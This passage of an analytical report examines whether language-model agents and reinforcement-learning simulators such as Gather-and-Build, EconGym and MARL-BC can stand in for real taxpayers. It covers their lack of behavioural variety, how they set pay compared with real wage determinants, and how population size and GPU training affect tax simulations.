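*Spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. From Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues.*

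In three of the four networks, the agents' behaviour varied far less than people's. The exception was the fixed uneven network, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours and agents with 16 face such different situations that they behave differently even if they follow the same rule.

The agents also differed from people in the rules they followed when deciding whether to cooperate. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. The agents often reacted more strongly, and on the fixed grid, those that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved some of the results, but the agents' rules still didn't match people's.

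The similarity in average cooperation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the best match from nine models. An economist who changed the payoffs, for example by adding a tax, would be relying on the decision rules, which were wrong. Too little variety can also distort the total, as in the chain of depositors, where one slightly more patient person stopped the run.

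### Rebuilding published experiments

A single game may be unrepresentative, so *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 published human studies. It tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 45 findings that later research had supported, such as that people offer more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. Each model simulated 6,588 participants per type of prompt.

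In 50% of the comparisons where people had shown an effect, the agents showed no effect or the opposite one. When the agents got the direction right, 54% of their effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. If such errors applied to an elasticity of 0.33, simulated estimates would often fall below 0.17 or above 0.66, and a planner would set very different taxes in the two cases.

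In one of the studies, people preferred a sure outcome when the choice was described as gains and a gamble when it was described as losses, but the agents often preferred the sure outcome in both cases. In another, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves, by 1.71 points. Among the agents, the gap was typically only 0.63 points.

More detailed personas helped little. Telling the model to act as a human participant did not improve agreement on average. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the main agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.034, and adding a life story as well changed almost nothing. Some individual scores changed a lot, in both directions. With a life story, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on studies of individual judgement but fell from 0.45 to 0.20 on strategic games. Most of the models that Liu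 and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive, so the most capable models might do better, though more capable models do not always behave more like humans.

### When a better model is a worse stand-in

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran 15 models through an experiment in which six traders forecast the price of an asset. The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. But the market price depends on the forecasts:

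price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so a shared high forecast nearly comes true. Human traders produced bubbles in five of six markets, with prices that could approach 1,000.

Five of the models also produced bubbles in at least some runs. Seven produced none but made biased forecasts. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, matched people better than standard economic theory did, though its bubbles grew faster than human ones and took longer to burst. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require enough ability to extrapolate a trend but not enough to work out what the asset is worth.

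Upgrading the language model can therefore make a simulation less realistic. Hoshino and colleagues found a similar problem in markets that match people to jobs or schools. Under a common matching procedure, participants do best if they rank their options honestly. Many people don't rank them that way, but language-model agents did so substantially more often than people. If a tax simulation used such agents, its taxpayers might be too rational, like those in the models it was supposed to replace.

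### Models that return probabilities

Decision models are a new type of AI that returns a probability for each available option instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, November 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models. It reported that the four decision models with the highest scores on a general benchmark captured the spread of human answers better than language models did in all three tests.

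The first test used a Federal Reserve survey that asked US households how their spending would change if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. The language models received the characteristics of 1,000 households. All but two of the models fitted the spread of answers worse than assigning equal probability to all seven options. In the second test, of five economic games, the models were better at giving the most typical human answer, but gave it too often.

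The third test is the closest to a decision about work. Applicants to a call centre had chosen between a standard office job and one with different conditions, such as working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, the applicants' choices shifted gradually from one job to the other. The decision models reproduced this gradual shift, whereas the language models switched abruptly. In a tax simulation, workers who all switched at the same wage would ignore several tax rises and then all react to the next one.

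The decision models are promising, but two problems remain. First, an estimated 25 to 30% of the human applicants had paid no attention and chosen at random, which the models hardly ever did. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the results, so the decision models matched only the attentive applicants. Second, a probability alone doesn't show whether people differ from one another or each person is undecided. Suppose a model gives every household a 30% chance of cutting its spending. If the program draws at random again each month, nearly all households will cut their spending in some months, whereas in reality 30% of them might do so every month and the rest never. The monthly total is the same in both cases, but the effects on savings and inequality over a year are very different.

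### Why the agents go wrong

The lack of variety is well established for both older and newer models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that training language models to be helpful assistants narrows their range of responses. Running one model many times also produces less variety than asking many people. In the asset market, groups of identical agents nearly always behaved the same way from run to run. When the team combined six models, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. Mixing models adds variety, but there is no reason to expect the differences between Qwen and Gemini to resemble those between taxpayers.

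It is less clear how sensitive the models are to wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which minor rephrasing changed the results. In the LLM Economist, the planner reached 85% of the best possible welfare, but only 63% without the instruction to stick with schedules that had worked well. With newer models, small wording changes in the Federal Reserve survey did not affect the conclusions. The content of the description still matters, as the life stories in the rebuilt experiments show.

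A modeller can also word a prompt to force a match with human behaviour. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a game in which people share $20 and mostly offer between $6 and $9. An agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would match them perfectly, but the instruction would make no sense in a game with $5. An agent told to be "self-interested but fair" might work in both. Testing on held-out data from the same game would not reveal the bad prompt, so they recommend testing on a different game.

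It is hard to rule out that language models are recalling the results of famous experiments. Ultimatum games appear in many textbooks, and a model that has learned the typical result may reproduce it without being able to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. The newest models have this problem too, since the data used to test the decision models were available before their training. However, training on a study doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its results. The agents in the rebuilt experiments missed half of the effects, even though many of the studies are classics.

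Manning and Horton dealt with recall by inventing 883,320 new games. They based their agents on a theory of how many steps ahead people think, and used fewer than 200 human decisions from an older game to choose the mix of agents. They then had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of the new games. On average, the agents gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as the same model did without special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a game-theoretic equilibrium did. This is the best evidence that language-model agents can predict behaviour in new situations. But it comes from an older model, GPT-4o, and covers only people's first move in short games, so it is weak evidence of how workers adjust to a tax over several years.

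Finally, Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a simulation's results can depend on its set-up, including who interacts with whom, in what order, and what the agents know at the start. In the LLM Economist, lengthening the tax year from 8 to 128 steps raised the planner's result from 62% to 90% of the best possible welfare. A newer language model doesn't remove this problem, because the modeller still chooses the set-up and, as in the bank-run study, writes the instructions.

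### Pilot studies and statistical correction

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three uses of simulated participants: trying out studies before running them on people, adding to human data, and replacing people altogether. The first use seems the safest, because the final results still come from people. A researcher can use simulated participants to cheaply find confusing instructions or choose among many designs.

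Simulated pilots can be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also showed effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If researchers used a model with both rates to screen 100 ideas, 10 of which would work on people, about 8 of the good ideas and 75 of the bad ones would pass. An idea that passed would be no more likely to work than one picked at random. The true false-positive rate may be lower, since some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect could also help, because simulated and human effect sizes correlate.

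Statistical correction uses a smaller human sample to remove the model's bias. One version estimates an average as follows:

corrected average = human average − λ × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for everyone else)

Suppose 200 people work 38 hours a week on average, and a language model predicts 41 for them and 42 for 10,000 other people from the same population. The model overestimates hours by 3, but this error cancels out because it affects both predictions. The difference between the predictions suggests that the 200 people work an hour less than the rest. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 38 − (41 − 42) = 39 hours. The researcher sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the predictions are useless, λ will be close to zero and the result will depend almost entirely on the human data.

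Combining simulated decisions with human ones has brought only small gains. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. Taxes pose a more basic problem, because correcting the simulated responses to a tax requires human responses to the same tax. If nobody has introduced the tax, a survey or laboratory experiment could provide some, but the corrected result would be only as realistic as the survey or experiment.

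Replacing people altogether requires much more than accurate predictions. Suppose a tax cut raises average hours from 40 to 40.5, and a model predicts 39.5 before the cut and 41 after it. Each prediction is off by only half an hour, but the estimated effect of the tax cut is 1.5 hours, three times the true effect. Hullman and colleagues therefore conclude that a good match with human results in earlier tests cannot justify using simulated participants alone to confirm a hypothesis.

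Li and Tao argue that agents can sound convincing while making decisions the wrong way, and that an agent's explanation of its choice is no evidence of how a person would choose. Many real policies also work through institutions, for example by changing the probability of an audit. Mentioning audits in the prompt is a poor substitute for including them in the simulation.

Supporters of language models reply that every model of behaviour is imperfect, and that economists still widely use perfectly rational agents, which fit people badly. This is a good argument for considering language models, but rational agents are easy to outperform. A language model would have to outperform stronger alternatives, such as Evans and Ganesh's calibrated learning agents, ideally at predicting the results of an experiment on hours of work that were not yet public when its training ended.

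## Why a skill number is a crude stand-in for a wage

A tax simulation also needs a rule for what people earn for their work. In Gather-and-Build, an agent that builds a house receives ten coins multiplied by a fixed skill number between 1 and 3. The simulation has no employers, contracts or pay negotiations, so an agent with a skill of 2.5 gets 25 coins for every house it builds.

### How Gather-and-Build sets pay

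Zheng and colleagues describe the coins as coming from a part of the wider economy that the simulation leaves out. An agent's skill is the value this outside market places on its houses. The market pays one builder 22.2 coins and another 11.3 for what looks like the same product, since every house takes the same materials and labour. The difference could equally reflect better workmanship, a well-known name or prejudiced buyers. Agents also have a collecting skill, which gives them a chance of picking up a bonus unit of material, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2021 that it made no difference to how agents should behave.

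The skill number goes back to the economist James Mirrlees, who founded the modern theory of income taxation in 1971. In his model, each person has a skill, and income is skill multiplied by labour. The government would like to tax skill, but it can see only income, and able people can avoid income tax by working less. Mirrlees had expected his analysis to support high tax rates and was surprised that it did not.

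The one-step economy that Zheng and colleagues used to check their planner against the Saez formula follows this model exactly. Skill in that economy is an hourly wage ranging from 1.24 to 159.1. In Gather-and-Build the range is much narrower, and it is not obvious how the team chose it.

The 2020 paper describes the four skills as the averages of the four quarters of a clipped Pareto distribution with exponent 4 and scale 1. In this distribution, most values lie close to the minimum, a few are much higher, and the chance of drawing a value above x is 1/x⁴. The four averages are 1.04, 1.13, 1.29 and 1.89, which would give payoffs of 10.4, 11.3, 12.9 and 18.9 coins. The reported payoffs are higher, at 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2.

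The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the numbers themselves suggest an answer. *aie train*, a public code repository with runs of the released simulation, lists the payoffs more precisely as 11.33, 13.27, 16.47 and 22.25. The following rule reproduces all four to within about 0.01:

payoff = 10 × min(3, 1 + 2(X − 1))

One can draw four values of X from the Pareto distribution, rank the resulting payoffs from lowest to highest, and average each rank over many draws. For example, the lowest of four values averages 16/15, which gives 10 × (1 + 2/15) = 11.33. The program very probably works this way, although the match alone can't prove it.

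The factor of 2 in the rule doubles each value's distance from the minimum. Without it, the top payoff would be about 1.6 times the lowest instead of 1.96 times. The rule uses no wage data. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had roughly adjusted skills and labour costs together, so that the income distribution of trained agents had about the same shape as the US distribution in 2018. Errors in pay and in labour costs can cancel out, so realistic incomes are no evidence of realistic pay.

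### Small gaps in pay, large gaps in income

Real pay varies more than the payoffs do. In the second quarter of 2026, the median full-time employee in the United States earned $1,251 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The best-paid tenth earned at least $2,924, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 90th percentile is thus 2.3 times the median, a larger ratio than that between the highest and lowest agents' payoffs.

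Four agents can't represent the extremes, so comparing them with the middle of the distribution is fairer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* covers full-time employees aged 25 and over. Among high school graduates who did not go to college, someone at the 75th percentile earned $1,439 a week and someone at the 25th $744, a ratio of 1.93. Gather-and-Build therefore has about as much variation in pay as the middle half of one educational group. The ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the same group is 3.2.

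The simulation mainly lacks very high pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a mean hourly wage of $33.54 and a median of $24.51 for May 2025. High earners pull the mean 37% above the median, while the mean of the simulation's four payoffs is only 6% above their median. This matters for tax policy because a large part of tax revenue comes from high earners.

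Incomes in the simulation differ much more than the payoffs for building a house. In a run without taxes in the *aie train* repository, wood and stone sold for about 4 coins each, so an agent with one unit of each could sell them for about 8 coins or use them to build a house. Building earned the least skilled agent 3.3 coins more than selling, and the most skilled agent 14.2 more for the same labour. The most skilled agent's payoff was only twice as high, but its gain from building instead of selling was more than four times as large. By the end of the run, the most skilled agent had earned about 1,600 coins after paying for materials, and the poorest had earned about 210.

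The poorest agent built nothing. Its income depended on how much wood it gathered and what builders would pay for it. Its building skill mattered only because it was too low to make building worthwhile. The skill number is therefore a piece rate for builders and has very little to do with what a gatherer earns.

Zheng and colleagues noticed a related problem with their human players, whose strategies affected their average earnings and therefore their "implied skill". Suppose two players each receive 16.5 coins per house, but one builds 20 houses while the other gets trapped in a corner and builds 10. A planner that uses only incomes would rate the first as twice as skilled.

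### What else determines a wage

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged differences between industries, but location alone can also affect actual wages as much as skill affects earnings in Gather-and-Build. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, registered nurses earned an average of about $77,000 a year in Alabama and South Dakota but $150,280 in California, 1.95 times as much. Living costs explain part of the gap, but income tax brackets don't adjust for them.

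**Industry.** In a 1988 paper, Alan Krueger and Lawrence Summers compared US workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics. Wages ranged from 37% above average in the petroleum industry to 37% below average in private household services. Critics replied that high-paying industries might simply attract people who are more able in ways the data don't record. David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi later used records that follow workers from one employer to another. They found that simple comparisons between industries overstate industry pay premiums, for the reason the critics gave. But looking only at people who change industry understates the premiums, because those who move to a better-paying industry tend to join its worse-paying firms. In their preferred estimates, the premiums still have a standard deviation of 12% across industries.

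**Employer.** In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis published a method for separating the contributions of workers and employers, using data on over a million French workers:

log wage = worker effect + employer effect + effect of experience and similar factors + unexplained part

The worker effect follows a person from job to job, and everyone at a firm shares its employer effect. Researchers can separate the two by tracking people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically see their pay rise by 10%, and those who move the other way see it fall by 10%, the firms' pay policies probably differ by about 10%.

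Studies using this method typically attributed around 20% of the variance in log earnings to employers. However, few people move between any two firms, so one worker's lucky raise can look like a generous pay policy. Stéphane Bonhomme and colleagues corrected for this error in data from the United States and several European countries. They found that the employers' share was considerably smaller and that high-wage workers clearly tend to work at high-wage firms. Even a small share of the variance can mean large differences in pay. If log wages have a standard deviation of 0.6, employer effects that account for 5% of the variance have a standard deviation of about 13% of pay.

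**Employers' market power.** An employer can pay less than a worker produces if few workers would leave over it. The standard formula is

wage = value of the worker's output × e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which a firm's supply of labour grows when it raises wages by 1%. José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu estimated e at about 4.8 from job applications on a large US website, which means that workers receive 83 cents of each extra dollar they produce. For US manufacturing plants, Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein put the average at only 65 cents.

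Workers can also bargain for a share of their employer's profits. According to a review by Card and colleagues, wages are typically 0.5% to 1.5% higher at firms where output per worker is 10% higher. Survey data show that US union members have earned roughly 10% to 20% more than comparable non-members since the 1930s.

Some jobs pay more because their working conditions are unpleasant. In an experiment with applicants to a call centre, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that the average applicant would give up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at a week's notice. Two people with equal skills can therefore earn different wages and be equally well off, and a planner that pursues equality of income would redistribute between them needlessly.

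**Discrimination.** Women working full time had median earnings of 83.4% of men's in the third quarter of 2026, according to the next edition of *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers*. This comparison doesn't adjust for occupation or experience. When Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn adjusted for these and many other factors using data for 2010, women's hourly pay was still about 8% lower than men's. That remaining gap may overstate discrimination, because some of it may have other causes, or understate it, because adjusting for occupation hides any discrimination that kept women out of better-paid jobs. A simulation that infers skill from pay would record the effects of discrimination as lower skill.

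Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 increases in US state minimum wages. The number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years, and the affected workers' pay rose by about 7%. If pay always equalled productivity, the increases would have put everyone who produced less than the new minimum out of work. One possible explanation is that employers with market power can pay more and still profit from the worker.

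An agent's skill in Gather-and-Build stays the same for all ten tax periods. Among full-time US employees, median earnings are $773 a week at ages 16 to 24 and $1,414 at ages 35 to 44. These are different people, but much of the gap reflects experience. Skills can also lose their value. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms still earned about 25% less several years later. A tax can influence how much people learn, which a simulation with fixed skills can't represent. In one extension of the AI Economist by Dizaji, agents can trade their house-building skills, so they can at least acquire skill.

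Even a perfect measure of ability would need more than one number, because a person can be an excellent programmer and a poor manager, and how much each skill pays depends on the job. *Dimensions of Skill* (Autor, 2026) treats good management and social skills as separate topics and asks why social skills have become more important over time.

### How the source of pay changes the best tax

These influences matter for tax design because people on the same income may affect others very differently when they work less. In Gather-and-Build, every coin an agent receives for a house counts as newly created value. Suppose only 16.5 of the 22.2 coins the most skilled agent receives per house reflected the house's value, and the other 5.7 came at someone else's expense. If a tax led this agent to build ten fewer houses, the planner would record a loss of 222 coins, although the economy had lost only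 165.

The effect on the best tax rate can be large. In one example, a group of top earners has an average income of $1.2 million, and a special tax rate applies to income above $400,000. Their income falls by 0.5% for every 1% reduction in the share they keep of each extra dollar. The government values a dollar equally whether it goes to the treasury or to anyone outside the group, and gives no weight to the top earners' welfare.

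If pay equals productivity, the best top tax rate is 57%. Raising it by one percentage point would bring in about $8,000 more per top earner if nobody reacted. But each top earner would react by earning $14,000 less, and the government would lose 57% of that, also about $8,000. Because the gain and the loss cancel out, the government can't raise more revenue by changing the rate.

Now suppose that 60% of the response comes from bargaining. With a higher tax, top earners bargain less hard for money that would otherwise go to colleagues or shareholders, so $8,400 of the $14,000 they no longer earn goes to other people. The higher tax is now clearly worthwhile, and the best rate rises to 83%. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva obtained both rates in a 2014 paper, using the same elasticities.

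Employers' market power has the opposite effect. If top earners received only 65 cents of each dollar they produced, their employers would lose about 54 cents for every dollar top earners stopped earning. The same calculation then gives a best rate of 34%.

| What lies behind the top earners' pay | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|
| They receive exactly what they produce | 57% |
| 60% of their response to tax is bargaining at others' expense | 83% |
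| They receive 65 cents of each dollar they produce | 34% |

*Calculated for the same incomes and the same elasticity of 0.5.*

The examples are extreme, and nobody has shown that the figure for manufacturing applies to people earning over a million dollars. But the incomes and the measured response to tax are the same in all three cases, so an economist with only tax returns could not tell which case applied.

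The AI Economist's planner would have the same difficulty, because its score counts only the simulated agents' coins. When pay and productivity differ, the planner could find the right tax rate only if its score also included what employers, colleagues and customers gain or lose.

### Pay in newer simulators

Later simulators have replaced the outside market with firms that need labour. On the EconGym platform, a household earns the wage multiplied by its efficiency and its hours. At a wage of $20, a household with an efficiency of 1.5 earns $30 an hour. The wage comes from the firms' side of the economy, and some types of household face random changes in income, so earnings can rise and fall over time.

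Mi and colleagues offer four types of firm, including a monopoly that sets both prices and wages. But 21 of their 25 example problems use perfectly competitive firms, which have to accept the market wage. These include all five on fiscal policy, such as the design of optimal taxes. A user who follows the list would therefore study taxes without the market power the platform can simulate. Switching to the monopoly would help only partly, because a single employer can hold down everyone's wage, but equally efficient workers still couldn't earn different wages at different firms.

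MARL-BC, a simulator that Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built from a standard model of the business cycle, gives each household two fixed numbers. One is its productivity as a worker and the other the productivity of its capital, and the second allows for unequal returns on savings. The household's wage is

wage = (1 − α) × Y/L × labour productivity

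where Y is the economy's total output, L is total labour weighted by productivity, and α is 0.36. Unlike the price of a house in Gather-and-Build, this wage depends on what everybody else does. If total labour rises by 10% and capital stays the same, all wages fall by about 3.4%, because each worker has less equipment. If a tax discourages work, wages rise and make up for some of the loss.

Gabriele and colleagues assume perfectly competitive markets, so differences in pay always reflect differences in productivity. In their experiments, labour productivity takes the values 0.98, 1 and 1.02, so the best-paid worker earns 4% more per hour than the worst-paid, a far smaller gap than in Gather-and-Build. They chose these values to show that the method works with households that differ, and the model could also handle wider gaps or productivity that changes over time.

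ABIDES-Economist models employers more fully, because each firm learns what wage to offer as well as what price to charge. A firm can learn that it can pay less when workers have nowhere else to go. How much less depends on the number of competing firms, and the published experiments have used very few firms and households. A low wage in a simulation with one employer is weak evidence about wages in a city with thousands of employers.

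| Simulator | What sets a worker's pay | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gather-and-Build | A fixed skill and an unlimited outside market | Employers, learning, falling prices |
| EconGym, as recommended for tax problems | The market wage times efficiency | Employer premiums and market power |
| MARL-BC | Total output, total labour and a fixed productivity | Employer premiums, market power, learning |
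| ABIDES-Economist | A wage that each firm chooses | Realistic numbers of competing employers |

None of these pay rules has a term for discrimination or union bargaining. An employer premium would be fairly easy to add. Gather-and-Build could have several outside buyers instead of one, with some paying 12% more than others for the same house, and agents could spend labour looking for a buyer who pays more. The modeller could take the size of the premiums from the research on employers. Deciding where the extra money comes from would be harder, and the tax example shows that this question is more important.

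### The case for a single number

Mirrlees had a good reason to give people only one skill. In his model, more skilled people earn more, so the government can treat a ranking by income as a ranking by skill. To check that a tax schedule will work as planned, it mainly has to make sure that no one would rather earn slightly less and pass for someone slightly less skilled. With several kinds of skill, people with very different abilities can have the same income, and the mathematics becomes much harder. A simulation doesn't need a neat formula, but it still helps to have a known answer to test the simulation against. The one-step economy had such an answer only because skill was a single number and nobody's work affected anyone else's pay.

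A modeller can also infer this number from tax data, as Saez showed in 2001. Suppose people choose their hours according to the formula introduced earlier, with an elasticity of one third, and face the same marginal tax rate. Someone with eight times the hourly wage then works twice as many hours and earns 16 times as much. So if one person earns $30,000 a year and another earns $480,000, the second must have eight times the skill. Saez also took account of the actual tax schedule and chose the distribution of skills that would produce the observed incomes.

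The inferred skills depend on the assumed elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, the richer person would have only four times the skill and would work four times as many hours. The method also reproduces the observed incomes whatever their cause, because it attributes all hourly pay to skill, including any part that comes from a generous employer, a strong union or prejudice.

Defenders can argue that using a skill number in place of a wage often does no harm, and their argument is strong when each person's pay is independent of everyone else's. Skill does not appear in the Saez formula, so if a nurse in a well-paying hospital responds to taxes like any other nurse on her income, the planner doesn't need to know why she earns more. The argument fails when a worker's decision to earn less makes someone else better or worse off. That happens to colleagues under bargaining and to employers who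 pay a worker less than she produces.

A single skill number is a reasonable choice for testing a learning method or for studying how incomes respond to a modest tax change. To study top tax rates, minimum wages or union power, a modeller needs to know how much of each wage reflects the worker's own output. Tax returns don't contain this information, so the modeller would have to combine them with records that link workers to their employers.

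## What changes when four agents become thousands

Even with realistic wages, an economy of four people would not work like a country. If unemployment averages 4%, a large country always has some people out of work. An economy of four would have no unemployment 85% of the time and a rate of at least 25% the rest of the time. Small numbers also affect prices, taxes and who is in the population.

### How small numbers distort a tax simulation

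**Luck.** An agent in Gather-and-Build earns more if wood happens to appear next to it. Across many agents, good and bad luck partly cancel out. If each agent's income varies independently with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), the average income of N agents varies with a standard deviation of

σ / √N

With four agents, half of the individual variation remains in the average. Halving it again takes 16 agents, and reducing it to 1% takes 10,000. Researchers can also reduce this noise by running a four-agent economy many times and averaging the results. But adding agents doesn't cancel out luck that affects everyone at once, such as a recession. If the incomes of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, at least about 32% of the individual variation remains in the average, however many agents there are.

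**Influence on prices.** If one of four equally large buyers of stone halves its purchases, total demand falls by 12.5%. A learning agent can therefore discover that buying less makes stone cheaper. Agents can also affect wages. In MARL-BC, the business-cycle simulator by Gabriele and colleagues, wages fall when total labour rises. Suppose four households supply equal amounts of labour and one of them, which has no savings, works 10% more. Total labour rises by 2.5% and wages fall by about 0.9%, so the household earns only 9% more. Among 200 households, it would earn almost the full 10% more.

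Some price effects remain in a large population. If a country raised its top tax rate and all high earners bought less, prices would still fall, as they did in Gather-and-Build. But no single buyer could lower the price by buying less.

Four people picked at random include someone from the top 1% only about 4% of the time, and that person would then make up a quarter of the population. With four agents and seven tax brackets, at least three brackets are also empty in every tax period, so the planner learns little about the rates there.

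Adding agents to Gather-and-Build would not produce a realistic top 1% either. Under the rule that reproduces the simulation's skill payoffs, one agent in 16 would reach the maximum of 30 coins per house, which is about 2.2 times the median. A full-time US employee has to earn a higher multiple of the median than that just to be in the best-paid tenth.

**Redistribution.** Because of the equal redistribution in Gather-and-Build, each agent gets back part of its own tax. If τ is the official marginal rate, the rate an agent really faces is

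τ × (1 − 1/N)

With four agents, a 40% tax therefore takes only 30% of each extra coin an agent earns. Agents that learn this have more reason to work than taxpayers in a large country with the same official rate. A planner trained on them will tend to set rates too high for such a country.

| Effect | 4 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual variation left in the average | 50% | 10% | 1% |
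| Fall in demand when one of N equal buyers halves its purchases | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Chance that a random sample includes someone from the top 1% | 4% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Real marginal rate under a 40% tax | 30% | 39.6% | 39.996% |

An individual's influence on prices and redistribution is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so it is already small with 100. The effect of chance shrinks more slowly as the population grows. Studying rare groups requires the largest populations, because a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 people from the top 1%.

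The planner's advantage over the Saez formula was smaller with ten agents than with four, but two population sizes are not enough to predict the result with thousands. Even with ten agents, a 40% tax takes only 36% of an extra coin, because the agent who pays it gets a tenth of the tax back when the revenue is shared equally.

### Why large populations were expensive

In reinforcement learning, each agent has to practise its decisions many times while the others are still changing theirs. In tests with MARL-BC, training 500 households for 100,000 periods on an ordinary processor took three to seven hours, depending on the learning algorithm.

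Traditional economic models have a different problem. A fully rational household has to predict wages and interest rates, which depend on how much everyone else saves. So in principle it has to track the entire distribution of wealth, which makes the calculation extremely hard if households differ in many ways.

Each decision by a language-model agent adds to the cost of a simulation. One EconAgent run simulating 100 households over 20 years took about two hours and cost about $30. At the same price per household, a million households would have cost $300,000.

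### One network for all agents

Researchers often save computing time by using one neural network for all agents, as Zheng and colleagues did. The network processes each agent's situation separately and produces a separate decision for each. A larger population also provides more training data.

Agents that share a network can still behave differently if the network receives the traits that distinguish them. Gabriele and colleagues simulated 20 households, of which three earned no return on their savings, 14 earned the normal return and three earned 20% more than that. The households with no return learned to spend almost everything they had in each period, while those with the highest return learned to spend very little and build up wealth.

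Simulated households can differ only in the ways the modeller includes as inputs. In the basic version of this economy, the network receives a household's savings, whether it has work, the economy's total capital and the state of technology. Any two households with the same values for these inputs make the same choice. Two real families with equal savings and similar jobs may act differently because one is more patient or has bad memories of debt. A modeller can add patience as an input, but needs data on how it varies between people.

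Sharing a network also removes differences in experience, because an agent that has just entered the economy decides as skilfully as one that has lived through several recessions. The network may model rare groups poorly too. If 1% of agents are very rich, they supply only 1% of the training data, and mistakes in their decisions have little effect on the average result. A simulation with 10,000 agents could therefore contain a top 1% that behaves unrealistically.

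### Replacing the crowd with its distribution

Mean-field methods save effort by letting each agent respond to the distribution of all the others, or to a summary of it, instead of to particular individuals. A typical calculation has four steps:

1. The modeller guesses how the summary, for example average savings, will change over time.
2. The program works out the best decisions for one agent who believes this guess.
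3. It simulates a large number of such agents and records how the summary really changes.
4. It corrects the guess and repeats the process until the guess and the result agree.

The best-known example is a 1998 model by the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. Households in this model differ only because some are luckier than others in finding work, and the economy switches between good and bad times. Krusell and Smith assumed that people predict the economy's capital, K, with a straight line:

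K next period = a + b × K this period

The law of motion is a line whose numbers, a and b, differ between good and bad times. It predicted capital almost perfectly, so households in the model hardly need to know how wealth is distributed.

The method works well when no individual is important and people affect each other only through totals such as capital. It is a poor choice for a town with one large employer, or for a bank run in which a single link between depositors decides the outcome. Gabriele and colleagues also say it is an open problem whether agents that each learn on their own always reach the state that a mean-field calculation predicts.

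### Training thousands of households on a graphics processor

Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, rewrote MARL-BC so that the entire simulation and the training run as one program on a graphics processor, a chip that performs many identical calculations at once. The program handles all households in parallel, and can also run several copies of the economy side by side. Only time has to pass step by step, because each period depends on the one before. The team describes the training time with a simple formula:

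training time ≈ D × (s + W/P)

D is the number of stages that must run one after another, and s is the fixed time needed to start each stage. W is the number of households the program processes at once across all copies of the economy, and P is the number of households the chip can process per second, which was about 10 million.

When the number of households, W, is well below 10,000, most of the running time is starting time, so extra households add little. Training for 100,000 periods took 22 seconds with 10 households and 36 seconds with 500. The original program, using the same learning algorithm, took about half an hour with 10 households and seven hours with 500. Above 10,000 households, the time grows in proportion to the population. The team tested up to 200,000 households, for which the formula gives a little over half an hour.

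Much of the improvement came from the new program rather than the graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the new program was between 94 and 179 times as fast as the original. The graphics processor made it at most another 7.7 times faster, and slowed it down when there were only ten households.

Montagnani and colleagues also describe EconoJax, a similar rewrite of the AI Economist. It trains 100 agents in fifteen minutes, whereas the original program took several days. In a Gather-and-Build economy with 100 agents, each agent would face almost the full official tax rate.

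### When 200 households are enough

Montagnani and colleagues checked their program by training households in the Krusell-Smith economy, where the correct result is known. They used R-squared, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, to measure how well the line predicted next period's capital.

| Population | R-squared in good times | R-squared in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| 200 households, before training | 0.836 | 0.945 |
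| 200 households, after training | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| 100,000 households, after training | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The other main results were also the same in both populations. The wealth distribution had two peaks, and richer households spent a smaller share of what they had. The team concludes that 200 households are enough to capture everything of interest. Gabriele and colleagues had obtained an R-squared above 0.99 with only 20 households.

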